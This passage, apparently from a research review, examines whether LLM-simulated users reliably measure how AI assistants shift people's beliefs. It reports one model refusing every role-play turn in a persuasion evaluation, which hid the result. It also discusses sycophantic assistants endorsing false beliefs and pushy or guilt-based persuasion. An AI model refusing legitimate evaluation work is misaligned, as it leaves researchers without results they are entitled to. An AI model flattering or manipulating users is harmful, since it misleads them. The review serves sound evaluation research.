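*The Illusion of Intervention* uses party, ideology and policy priorities as traits that should stay fixed. This is reasonable when the treatment is a chat about a film. It seems much less safe when the assistant may be shaping opinions, though this is an inference the paper didn't test. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots changed people's views on public policy more often than information cards did, so a difference in simulated users' politics could be drift or the effect the tester is looking for. A tester who assumed drift and wrote the nurse's politics into her persona might erase part of the real effect.

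Facts settled before the conversation, such as where the nurse grew up or what her parents' jobs were, are safer but may be too loosely connected to the belief to reveal much. In the book experiment, demographic answers hardly differed between conditions for some models, although the measured effect changed from round to round. A better question might be whether anyone in her family has ever lost money on shares, since that is in the past and close to the topic. A small human study could confirm that talking to the assistant doesn't change how real people answer.

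Writing many opinions into the persona may also make the simulated user artificially hard to influence. This too is an inference, but there is evidence for it. When Jang and colleagues left the simulated citizens' starting positions unstated, about half changed sides over three rounds. When one line in the first-round instructions restated the position, almost none changed sides in the main model, and movement also fell in the other five models. In Ren and colleagues' tests, stating one preference sometimes weakened the effect of a different trait, by almost a quarter in the worst case.

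The repair in *The Illusion of Intervention* could also make simulated users too rigid to persuade. Once a persona says that immigration has hurt the local economy, the respondent will probably call it a high priority after reading either statement. The TVD would fall and the measured effect would stabilize, but the same would happen if the repair had removed the drift and left the respondent open to persuasion. A tester could distinguish the two cases by giving the simulated nurse, with the repair applied, a correction that should persuade almost anyone, such as a letter from her employer showing that it matches pension contributions when she thought it didn't. If she still denies it, her persona is too rigid for measuring persuasion.

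## Whether simulated users change their minds as much as people do

If the tester gets rid of the drift, so that the nurse who talks to the assistant and the nurse in the baseline are the same person, the 11-point shift measures the assistant's effect on a simulated nurse. Real nurses might move by 3 points or by 30. In 2026 several research groups compared simulated users with people who had seen the same arguments.

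### How far people move

How much people change their minds varies between studies and sets of questions, so simulated users have no single human figure to match. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that people changed their views by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale after discussing one set of questions with a chatbot, and by 1.30 points for another set. These averages count changes in either direction. On a 100-point scale they would be about 9 and 13, somewhat below the 16 points in Shen and colleagues' advice chats.

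People also differ in how much they change their minds, which an average hides. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with 84 people for four turns about whether social media are making people stupid. On average, these people moved about 23 points towards GPT-5's side. But 44 of them moved only 4 points on average, while the other 40 moved 44 points, even after drifting part of the way back. If every simulated user moved 23 points, they would match the overall average but misrepresent how much almost everyone moved.

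The split into two groups is partly an artefact, because the researchers told their clustering algorithm to find two groups, and it would have divided even a smooth spread of people that way. The researchers acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how much people's views changed, and that they would need more data to distinguish finer patterns. Still, simulated users have to reproduce the many people whose views barely change after four rounds of argument.

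### Simulating 391 people one at a time

The closest comparison so far is in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, people rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

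Six language models then simulated each person. The prompt contained the person's starting rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details, scores on a short personality test and the same three comments. The model supplied the person's final rating and ranking. This tests only a single step of belief change, without any conversation, but it gives 1,173 matched pairs for each model.

| Model | Average difference (person minus simulated user) | Average size of error |
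|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six models. The individual prediction errors in the last column are less encouraging. If one person ends at 2 and another at −2, and the model predicts 0 for both, the average difference is zero although each prediction is off by two points. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference of the six models but the second-largest errors.

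A tester who only wants an assistant's average effect might not mind individual errors, as long as they cancel out. Here they cancelled partly because the researchers pooled three topics and several sets of comments. Within separate topics and sets, people and models differed in ways that offset each other in the total, so the errors might not cancel in an evaluation about investing alone.

Pohl and colleagues don't compare these errors with the simplest prediction, that nobody changes their mind. Every model had the person's starting rating and could have repeated it. Its average error would then have equaled the average size of the human shifts, which Pohl and colleagues plot but don't give as a number. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether an error of 0.64 shows any skill at predicting change.

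The data from Shen and colleagues allow a comparison between predicted and actual changes in people's ratings. The average size of participants' shifts was 15.7 points, so predicting no change would have been wrong by that much on average. Four language models were given each whole conversation and the starting rating, and their predictions of the final rating were wrong by 14.3 to 16.6 points. GPT-4o was a little better than predicting no change, and Llama 3.1 was a little worse. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict whose ratings would change and in which direction, but they were much worse at predicting by how much.

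### Too many small changes

In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, all six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a small amount. People who changed their ratings tended to change them further. The models also gave too many neutral answers and generally too few at the extremes.

A simulation that gets the average change right could still hide a large effect on one person. Suppose an assistant moves one nurse by 60 points and the other nineteen not at all. A simulation that moves all twenty by 3 points has the same average, but the tester would see a slight effect on everyone and miss the nurse who might put her savings into a single stock.

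The size of a simulated shift can also depend on how the tester words the statement. Half of the participants saw the claim that everyone should receive a basic income, and the other half saw the opposite claim. People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts with both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). Among users simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 0.54 points with the first wording and 0.05 with the second. A tester who used only the first wording would have concluded that the simulated users changed their minds about as much as people did, while a tester who used only the second would have concluded that they hardly changed them at all.

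All of these results depend on giving the model each person's real starting view. When Pohl and colleagues had six models generate the starting rating from the rest of the persona, all six got the distribution of starting views wrong and then produced systematically biased final ratings. But removing demographic details and personality scores from the persona made no consistent difference in the three models they tested. So someone has to ask real nurses what they believe about investing, because a tester can't expect an age, a job and a personality profile to produce the right starting belief.

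Newer and larger models may do better, though the evidence is mixed. Errors mostly fell with size within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, but GPT-5.2 had larger errors than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models were not consistently more or less likely to have a systematic bias. The models' training data may also have included the Reddit comments and people's reactions to them, which would make the models look more like people here than they would on new material.

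### Which arguments work

Simulated users who changed their minds too much or too little could still rank assistants correctly if they responded to the same arguments as people. But Pohl and colleagues found no relation between the models' rankings of the comments and those of the people they were simulating (average correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02). Each model tended to pick the same comments as convincing regardless of whom it was simulating, whereas people disagreed with one another.

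*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studied this with a much larger set of arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the person who wrote the post and judged one reply at a time.

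Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, with GPT-5.5 doing best. The study didn't ask other people to make the same guesses. A stranger reading a post might not do much better than the models, since the writer may have had reasons for changing their mind that they never wrote down.

The models agreed with people on some broad points. Longer replies and replies with links to other sites were more likely to succeed with both. Beyond that, their tastes differed:

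- People were more likely to accept a reply whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, which the researchers read as a sign of new ideas. Models preferred replies that stayed close to the post.
- Confident wording helped to persuade people but had no detectable effect on models.
- Talk of "we" and "our" made models less likely to change their view and had no clear effect on people.
- Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. Only about 60 replies were of this kind, so the gap is uncertain.
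- Models gave more weight than people did to authority and personal experience.

Moore and colleagues have some evidence on the last point. In their main text conversations, people changed their views less when GPT-5 emphasized its own credibility more. That sample had only 32 people and the result was barely significant, but the researchers found the same pattern in 750 earlier debates. If models do overrate credentials and underrate emotion, simulated users will make an assistant that boasts of its expertise seem too persuasive and one that plays on guilt seem not persuasive enough. The second mistake is probably worse, because evaluations of manipulation are meant to catch tactics like playing on guilt.

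Using several models to play the user wouldn't necessarily fix this. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging their answers would preserve many of their shared mistakes.

### Playing the user or predicting the user

Some of the eight models were far too easy to persuade and others too hard. The true acceptance rate was 50% because of how the researchers chose the replies, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of them and GLM-4.7 about 33%.

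Chen and colleagues then asked each model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the writer's mind, instead of playing the writer. Every model accepted fewer replies in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20% for the same posts and replies.

They suspect the cause is sycophancy. A model playing the writer receives the argument as a message addressed to it, and its training makes it tend to agree with whoever is writing. This tendency is weaker when the model acts as an observer. Under the observer's instructions, most features of the text also had an influence closer to the one they have on people. But the level of malleability was still unrealistic, because all eight models now missed far too many real changes of mind.

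So the prompts "you are a nurse" and "predict what this nurse would say" may give very different results. Like telling the model about the experiment, the second prompt is easy to use for the final rating but not for the conversation.

### Persuasion by repetition

To test a very weak argument, Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that sent one sentence every turn, saying that the proposition was true or that it was false, without giving reasons. They then compared how far this moved the simulated users with how far GPT-5's arguments moved them.

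On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary prompted user moved 0.076 further in response to the bare repetition, and one whose prompt described the belief network moved 0.098 further. The Bayesian-network user moved 0.069 less, probably in large part because its formula depends on logic, emotion and authority, and a bare assertion contains little of them.

The worst case was the proposition that governments should have the right to censor the internet. A prompted user started at 0.03 and stayed there after GPT-5's arguments, but the repeated sentence moved it from 0.03 to 0.92.

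Nobody tested the repeated sentence on people, so these figures have no human baseline, but it would be strange if four copies of one sentence persuaded people better than GPT-5 did. The fault also changes which assistant looks most persuasive. When the researchers compared five leading models with the repeating program, the program came second with the ordinary prompted user, first with the user that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian-network user.

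Prompted users also moved more easily in one direction than the other. In matched pairs of conversations, GPT-5 argued for a proposition with a user who rejected it, and against it with a user who accepted it equally firmly. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the user with the network in its prompt moved from a belief of 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but started at 0.99 and stayed there when GPT-5 argued against. Across 54 pairs, the average gap between the shifts in the two directions was 0.236 for this user, 0.154 for the ordinary prompted user and 0.077 for the Bayesian-network user.

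Real people would also show a gap if one side of a question had better arguments, so a smaller gap isn't always better, although the researchers treat it that way. But a gap of 0.92 is hard to explain that way. An assistant would look extraordinarily persuasive if it were tested only on arguing for felons' voting rights, and harmless if it were tested only on arguing against them.

These faults hardly appeared in a more ordinary test. Moore and colleagues started each simulated user from the beliefs of a real participant, ran the conversation about social media, and compared the outcome with that of another person who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian-network user and 0.145 for both prompted users, compared with 0.151 for using one person to predict another. So on one familiar topic, with a competent persuader and accurate starting beliefs, prompted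 users did about as well as a real person used as a substitute. The researchers call this a pilot result. It also shows that a simulated user can pass a reasonable-looking test and still be persuaded by a sentence repeated four times.

### Following other people

A simulated user might overreact to an assistant's arguments, and also to what the assistant says other people think. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) simulated 341 people from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Those people had rated how true a statement was, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and then had a chance to revise their own rating. Twelve open models went through the same steps, with personas based on the participants' demographics and personality.

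To measure conformity, the researchers took the gap between each person's first rating and the average of the other people's ratings they saw, then correlated it with the change in the person's rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for eleven of the twelve models, between 0.34 and 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The exception was a small Qwen model with a correlation of −0.02, which means that its ratings did not consistently move toward or away from other people's.

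The comparison is harder to interpret because the models had to generate their own starting beliefs. Their ratings correlated with the real participants' ratings at 0.31 at best. Models that reason before they answer tended to reject the statements from the start, possibly because two-thirds of the statements were false and the models identified them as false. A model that starts further from the people around it has more room to move towards them. Proma and colleagues therefore show that a simulation of this kind is too conformist as a whole, but not how much of the excess conformity comes from the step where beliefs change.

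The participants also chose whose ratings they wanted to see in later rounds. Compared with real participants, most of the models that could complete this step chose people whose views were further from their own. In a longer simulation, such users would hear more disagreement than people usually choose to hear, which could change what they end up believing.

### Why one correction factor cannot fix it

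*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gives evidence that simulated users' opinions don't shift by a fixed multiple of how far people's do, so a tester can't correct the results by, for example, halving them all. The study used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters read and discussed balanced policy briefings. Afterwards, the voters were slightly less hostile towards the other party. Five models played these voters, read the briefings and answered the same questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

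| | Change in hostility | Factor needed to match people |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.42 |

Three of the models produced simulated voters whose views shifted five to seven times as far as real voters' views did. With DeepSeek the views barely shifted, and with GPT-5.1 they shifted in the opposite direction from real voters' views. The correction for DeepSeek is absurd because it multiplies what is probably noise by ten and reverses its direction. The exact sizes of the shifts call for some caution because the real voters also met for organised discussion, while the simulated voters only read the briefings, and three of the models simulated only 100 voters each.

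A separate factor for each model wouldn't be enough either, because the error changes with the question. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 about policy. On questions about the voter's own party, its answers moved in the right direction but too far. A factor calculated from one kind of question would make some answers to other kinds worse.

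Part of the movement was unrelated to the briefings. When Wali and Tayyab replaced them with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the human change. Subtracting this baseline increases GPT-5.1's induced shift from +0.50 to +1.25 and shrinks Gemini's from −1.36 to −0.61. A good baseline removes some of the error, but the two models still shift in opposite directions.

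Multiplying the simulated changes by a constant also can't correct the pattern that Pohl and colleagues found. If twenty simulated nurses each move by 3 points, no factor will produce nineteen who don't move and one who moves by 60. If simulated users are persuaded more by the assistant that persuades people less, multiplying will also leave the two assistants in the wrong order.

A tester could instead adjust malleability in the prompt. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), telling language models to be open-minded made them change their beliefs more often. Models differed widely, however. On one set of questions, with a single persuader, Phi-4 changed its belief 35% of the time and GPT-4o-mini never did. The experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how to set malleability to match people. A prompt tuned to match people on investing would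 still need a new check for health or politics, since these results give no evidence that the same setting would work there.

### Beliefs after minutes, preferences after months

These comparisons look almost entirely at what people believe right after reading or talking. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs lasted for weeks. But none of the comparisons tests whether a simulated user's new belief fades at the same rate as a person's, and Shen and colleagues say it is an open question how long their participants' shifts last.

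Much less is known about preferences. The closest these studies come to measuring them is a part of Moore and colleagues' experiment in which 106 people each chose a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 changed their ratings significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. The researchers didn't test simulated users on those decisions, so we can't say whether they would change their minds as much as people did.

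Opinions about an argument may also be a poor guide to choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with either a language model or another person. They found the model more convincing and trustworthy, but the amount they gave didn't differ between the two groups, or from the amount given by people who got no advice. A simulated user could therefore match people's ratings of the adviser perfectly and still mispredict how much they donate.

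Simulating months of use would add another problem, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift, as distinct from user drift, where the condition changes who the user is. Each of the nurse's conversations after the first would have to start from the belief the simulation gave her at the end of the previous one. The researchers' models avoided systematic bias only when they started from a real person's view, which would be available only for the first conversation. A tester could replace the simulated beliefs with new survey answers every few weeks, but would then be running much of the long human study that the simulation was meant to avoid.

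## Whether simulated users resist and leave as people do

The comparisons so far covered what simulated users believe after an argument. In a conversation, the assistant also adapts to the user's replies. If the nurse with $8,000 in savings answers a pitch for shares with "isn't that risky?", the assistant will probably talk about risk next. If she answers "sounds great", it may start recommending brokers, and if she closes the app, it can't persuade her further. A simulated nurse who objects at the wrong moments, or never leaves, has a conversation that few real nurses would have, and her final rating reflects that conversation.

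### Challenges and endorsements

Huang compared real and simulated user replies using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Huang selected points where the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated as their own. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A second language model labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were which. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

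In the 1,777 conversations where both the real and the simulated user replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both:

real users: 20.5 − 8.2 = 12.3 points

Luna: 27.1 − 27.1 = 0 points

stance gap: 0 − 12.3 = −12.3 points

The 95% margin of error for the gap runs from −17 to −8. Luna also pushes back too often overall, but the subtraction removes any constant excess, so the gap measures only how much less Luna's pushback depends on whether the assistant agrees with Luna.

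Some of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang's main count excludes these messages. Another language model read 40 of them and judged that about half insisted on the original request in different words. If 30% to 50% of such messages are really pushback, the gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them are, it disappears.

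### Correcting its own opinion

Luna's pushback depends much more on whether the assistant is right. Huang had a language model judge the assistant's position in each conversation. After an endorsement, that position is also the user's own.

| Assistant's reply | Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
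| Endorsement | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the strangest, because Luna disputes a view it is supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer would wait forever to see it happen. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees it. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite wait comes from the choice of coordinates and that the argument fails. Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of 20 conversations where it had disputed an endorsement, and no real user did.

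This could hide the effect of a flattering assistant, although that is an inference, because Huang measured replies and not beliefs. Flattery does most damage when the user is wrong and the assistant agrees. If each reply were independent, a real user would go through three false endorsements in a row without objecting about 68% of the time, and Luna about 7% of the time. Luna's objections might make the assistant back down before the false belief could grow. An honest assistant would challenge the false belief, and Luna pushes back against such challenges about as often as people do. The simulation would then be roughly right about the honest assistant but understate the harm done by the flattering one.

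These results rely entirely on labels from language models. The main judge of correctness comes from the same family as Luna, so the label "incorrect" partly reflects what models in that family have learned. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge for 150 of the challenges, Luna's pushback rate still doubled when the assistant was wrong (from 25% to 50%), but real users' rate also nearly doubled (from 14% to 27%).

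Nobody assigned the assistant's stance at random either, so the people it contradicted may have made odder claims or been more argumentative to begin with. Huang also used different procedures to find challenges and endorsements. In the largest batch found with a single procedure, the gap was −8 points, with a margin of error just wide enough to include zero.

### Other simulators and two repairs

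Other models came closer to matching real users' sensitivity to stance. Huang tested the Claude models on only about 195 conversations, so the figures for those models are rough.

| Simulator | Pushback after challenge | Pushback after endorsement | Difference | Real users' difference, same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 |
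| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Sonnet and Opus react to stance roughly as people do, but they push back at least twice as often. Haiku is closest to people in how often it pushes back, but the sample is too small to tell whether its sensitivity to stance is more like Luna's or real users'. A tester who chose a simulator by its overall rate of pushback could easily pick one whose pushback doesn't depend on whether the assistant agrees with it.

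Huang tried two ways of fixing Luna. The first was to show it three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. This brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but Luna still pushed back about as often after challenges (24.0%) as after endorsements (23.5%). Huang concluded that examples teach a simulator how users talk but not when they push back.

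The other repair was to tell Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference in Luna's pushback between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 for real users in the same conversations. Luna pushed back less often when the assistant endorsed its false views (41.3%, down from 56.6%). But it disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%), so it was still checking facts.

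The instruction also mentioned agreement explicitly, so Luna may just have been following it. Limiting a model's knowledge through a prompt is hard in any case. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, cite earlier work in which models did not stay within such limits, and they build the limits into the simulator's structure rather than the prompt.

### Failing to leave

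The main comparison leaves out people who never replied. The gap grew to −17 points when Huang counted silence as no pushback in a random sample of 300 conversations. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna left slightly more often after an endorsement.

An early study of leaving, *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), gave nine language models a user's first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked them to write the user's next message if they expected one. The models continued the conversation 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, about as often when the real user had stopped as when the user had gone on. People given the same task were better at predicting when a conversation would end.

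Newer models leave more readily, but usually at the wrong time. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 735 real conversations that ended after eight turns and asked models after each turn whether the user would give up. GPT 5.4 identified the right turn 3.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10.7%, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight turns at random. The researchers also altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to make it behave more like a user. At the strongest setting, it left 67% of conversations early, up from 48%, but identified the right turn no more often.

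The evidence closest to persuasion comes from sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their children, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model the start of a real chat and asked it to write the parent's next message. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?" A model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones.

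The error was larger after the agent made a sales pitch than after it asked a neutral question. After a pitch, real parents weighed up the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated parents 75.2%. After a neutral question, the rates were 3.5% and 4.7%. An evaluation with these simulated users would make a pushy assistant look more persuasive than it is, but might score a gentler one fairly.

Chen also told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. This removed nearly all of the average error, but simulated parents were too reluctant in chats where the real parent went on to pay, and still slightly too keen in chats where the real parent didn't. Chen concludes that the model can't identify which parents should lose interest.

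That test seems harsh, because a parent who is about to give up often knows it before the transcript shows it. Even a simulated user that perfectly matched the average parent with the same chat history would seem too keen compared with parents who later refused, and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The instruction may have helped more than Chen allows with estimating an assistant's average effect, though the figures for sales pitches come from the version without that instruction.

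### What customer-service tests can show

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, people complained more, while simulated users more often tried another approach.

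The simulated feedback was also too positive. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and its answers indicated more willingness to use the agent again. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same excessive praise in a comparison with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 kinds of subject. UserLM-8b, the model trained on real users' messages, came closer to people's feedback but was still poor at deciding when to stop.

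Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The study also compared success rates with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers set the difficulty levels using the results of only five simulated runs per task, so chance probably inflates both gaps. Chance is less likely to explain why one gap is larger, because both groups drew from the same 18 tasks.

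These studies are only indirect evidence about persuasion, because their participants were playing customers with assigned goals. Someone told to return a lamp has no real choice about whether to keep it, so a higher success rate doesn't mean that simulated users change their beliefs more easily. The way simulated users talk probably does carry over, because the same models would play the nurse. If she is too polite and volunteers her whole financial situation in her first message, the assistant will have more it can use to persuade her than it would with a real nurse.

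Simulated users may err in different directions in different settings. Simulated customers complain too little, while Luna disputes too much, possibly because a claim about black holes gives a model more to fact-check than a customer's task does. A tester therefore can't assume that simulated users are generally too agreeable and correct for that.

### Varying the assistant's stance

Testers could adapt Huang's comparison to check their own simulated users. Suppose the simulated nurse says that a share fund can't lose money over ten years, which is false. The tester writes one reply that agrees and one that disagrees, then does the same for a true claim, such as that shares can fall sharply in a single year. These four conditions separate the effect of agreeing with the nurse from the effect of being correct. The tester runs each condition many times and records how often she pushes back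 and how often she leaves.

Each person then sees one of the same four exchanges, chosen at random. Huang recommends randomising stance and correctness in this way. If people's resistance differed between conditions as much as it did in WildChat (20.5% against 8.2%), about 125 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The simulated nurse passes if her resistance changes between conditions about as much as people's does, even if she is somewhat more argumentative in every condition.

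*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check by having people shop for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. People were more frustrated with the confusing one. A simulated user with only a prompt adapted least realistically, although the prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed. Simulated users that had learned from real conversations with the helpful assistant adapted more realistically to the confusing one. Real examples helped here but not in Huang's study, perhaps because a model can more easily show annoyance at bad service than defend a belief it knows to be false.

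*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 programming sessions with two versions of a coding assistant. One repeated the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other avoided them. The second version should do better because it gives the user less to complain about. With three existing types of simulated user, the second version won only 51% to 56% of comparisons, which could be chance. It won 66% with the paper's own simulated user, which tracks what the person wanted and what would make them object. Yet one of the existing types imitated real users' individual replies almost as well as the new one (51.3 against 53.2 out of 100).

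General realism scores are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Three existing sets of measures each caught only five or six, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for normal ones.

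Testers should also read some of the replies. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was asked to play someone whom an assistant was trying to persuade. It refused on all 672 turns, and the software recorded each refusal as no change of opinion. Anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the assistant couldn't persuade anybody.

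## Checking simulated effects against experiments with people

A tester can read a few replies and catch a simulated user that refuses to play its role. A simulated user that gives sensible answers but changes its beliefs or desires by the wrong amount is much harder to notice, because each answer looks fine on its own. Running the same experiment with people would reveal the error, but it is expensive, so many testers only check whether the simulated answers resemble human ones.

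### Realistic answers, wrong effects

That check measures response realism, which is how closely simulated answers resemble people's answers within one condition. A preference-shift evaluation needs effect accuracy, which depends on the difference between two conditions:

error in the effect = error with the assistant − error under the baseline

Suppose real nurses average 50 on the investing statement after the baseline and 54 after talking to the assistant, so the true effect is 4 points. One simulator gives 35 and 39, so both averages are 15 points too low but the effect is correct. Another gives 47 and 57, so both averages are only 3 points off but the effect is 10 points, 2.5 times the true effect. Comparing only the averages would favor the second simulator, even though the first estimates the effect better.

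*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both kinds of error in the same simulations. The simulations were based on a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading a message about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. Three language models then played every participant, using the person's age, education, possessions, politics and a few other details. The models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees (up to eight) the person earned through a work task.

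The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points out of 100, only slightly worse than those of two simple regressions (23.0 and 23.7). Their predictions of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4.

This comparison is a bit unfair to the models. The regressions were fitted to data from people in every condition, including those who received the interventions, and nobody has such data for an assistant that people haven't tried yet. Li and Ji also calculated effects separately for each country, with an average of only 80 people per condition, so some of the error is noise in the human results. But the regressions missed by 4.4 points, so noise probably can't explain much more than that, and the models missed by twice as much.

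The results on choosing a prompt are more worrying for testers. Li and Ji compared prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a tester would have to do before knowing any effects. The prompt that showed the model real answers from six similar people gave the smallest individual errors in all three models, but it made the estimated effects worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, or about three and a half trees out of eight, even though the examples for treated users came from people who had received the same treatment.

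Another prompt had the model work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of duty before answering. It made the simulated effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the overall errors to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. The results for individual errors were mixed, so a tester looking only at realism could easily have overlooked this prompt.

The better prompt was less realistic in another respect. Among real participants, belief in climate change hardly correlated with action (0.11). Among users played by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Simulated people act on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. A simulated nurse who comes to like shares will therefore probably buy some, whereas in the petition experiments, changes in people's attitudes hardly predicted whether they signed. Telling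 the model to treat attitudes and behaviour separately increased the errors for action in all three interventions that Li and Ji tried this on.

Developers can also train a model on past experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 studies. In studies the model had never seen, its predictions came 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before the training. This improved response realism, but given Li and Ji's results, it isn't safe to assume that the treatment effects improved as well.

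### Newer models

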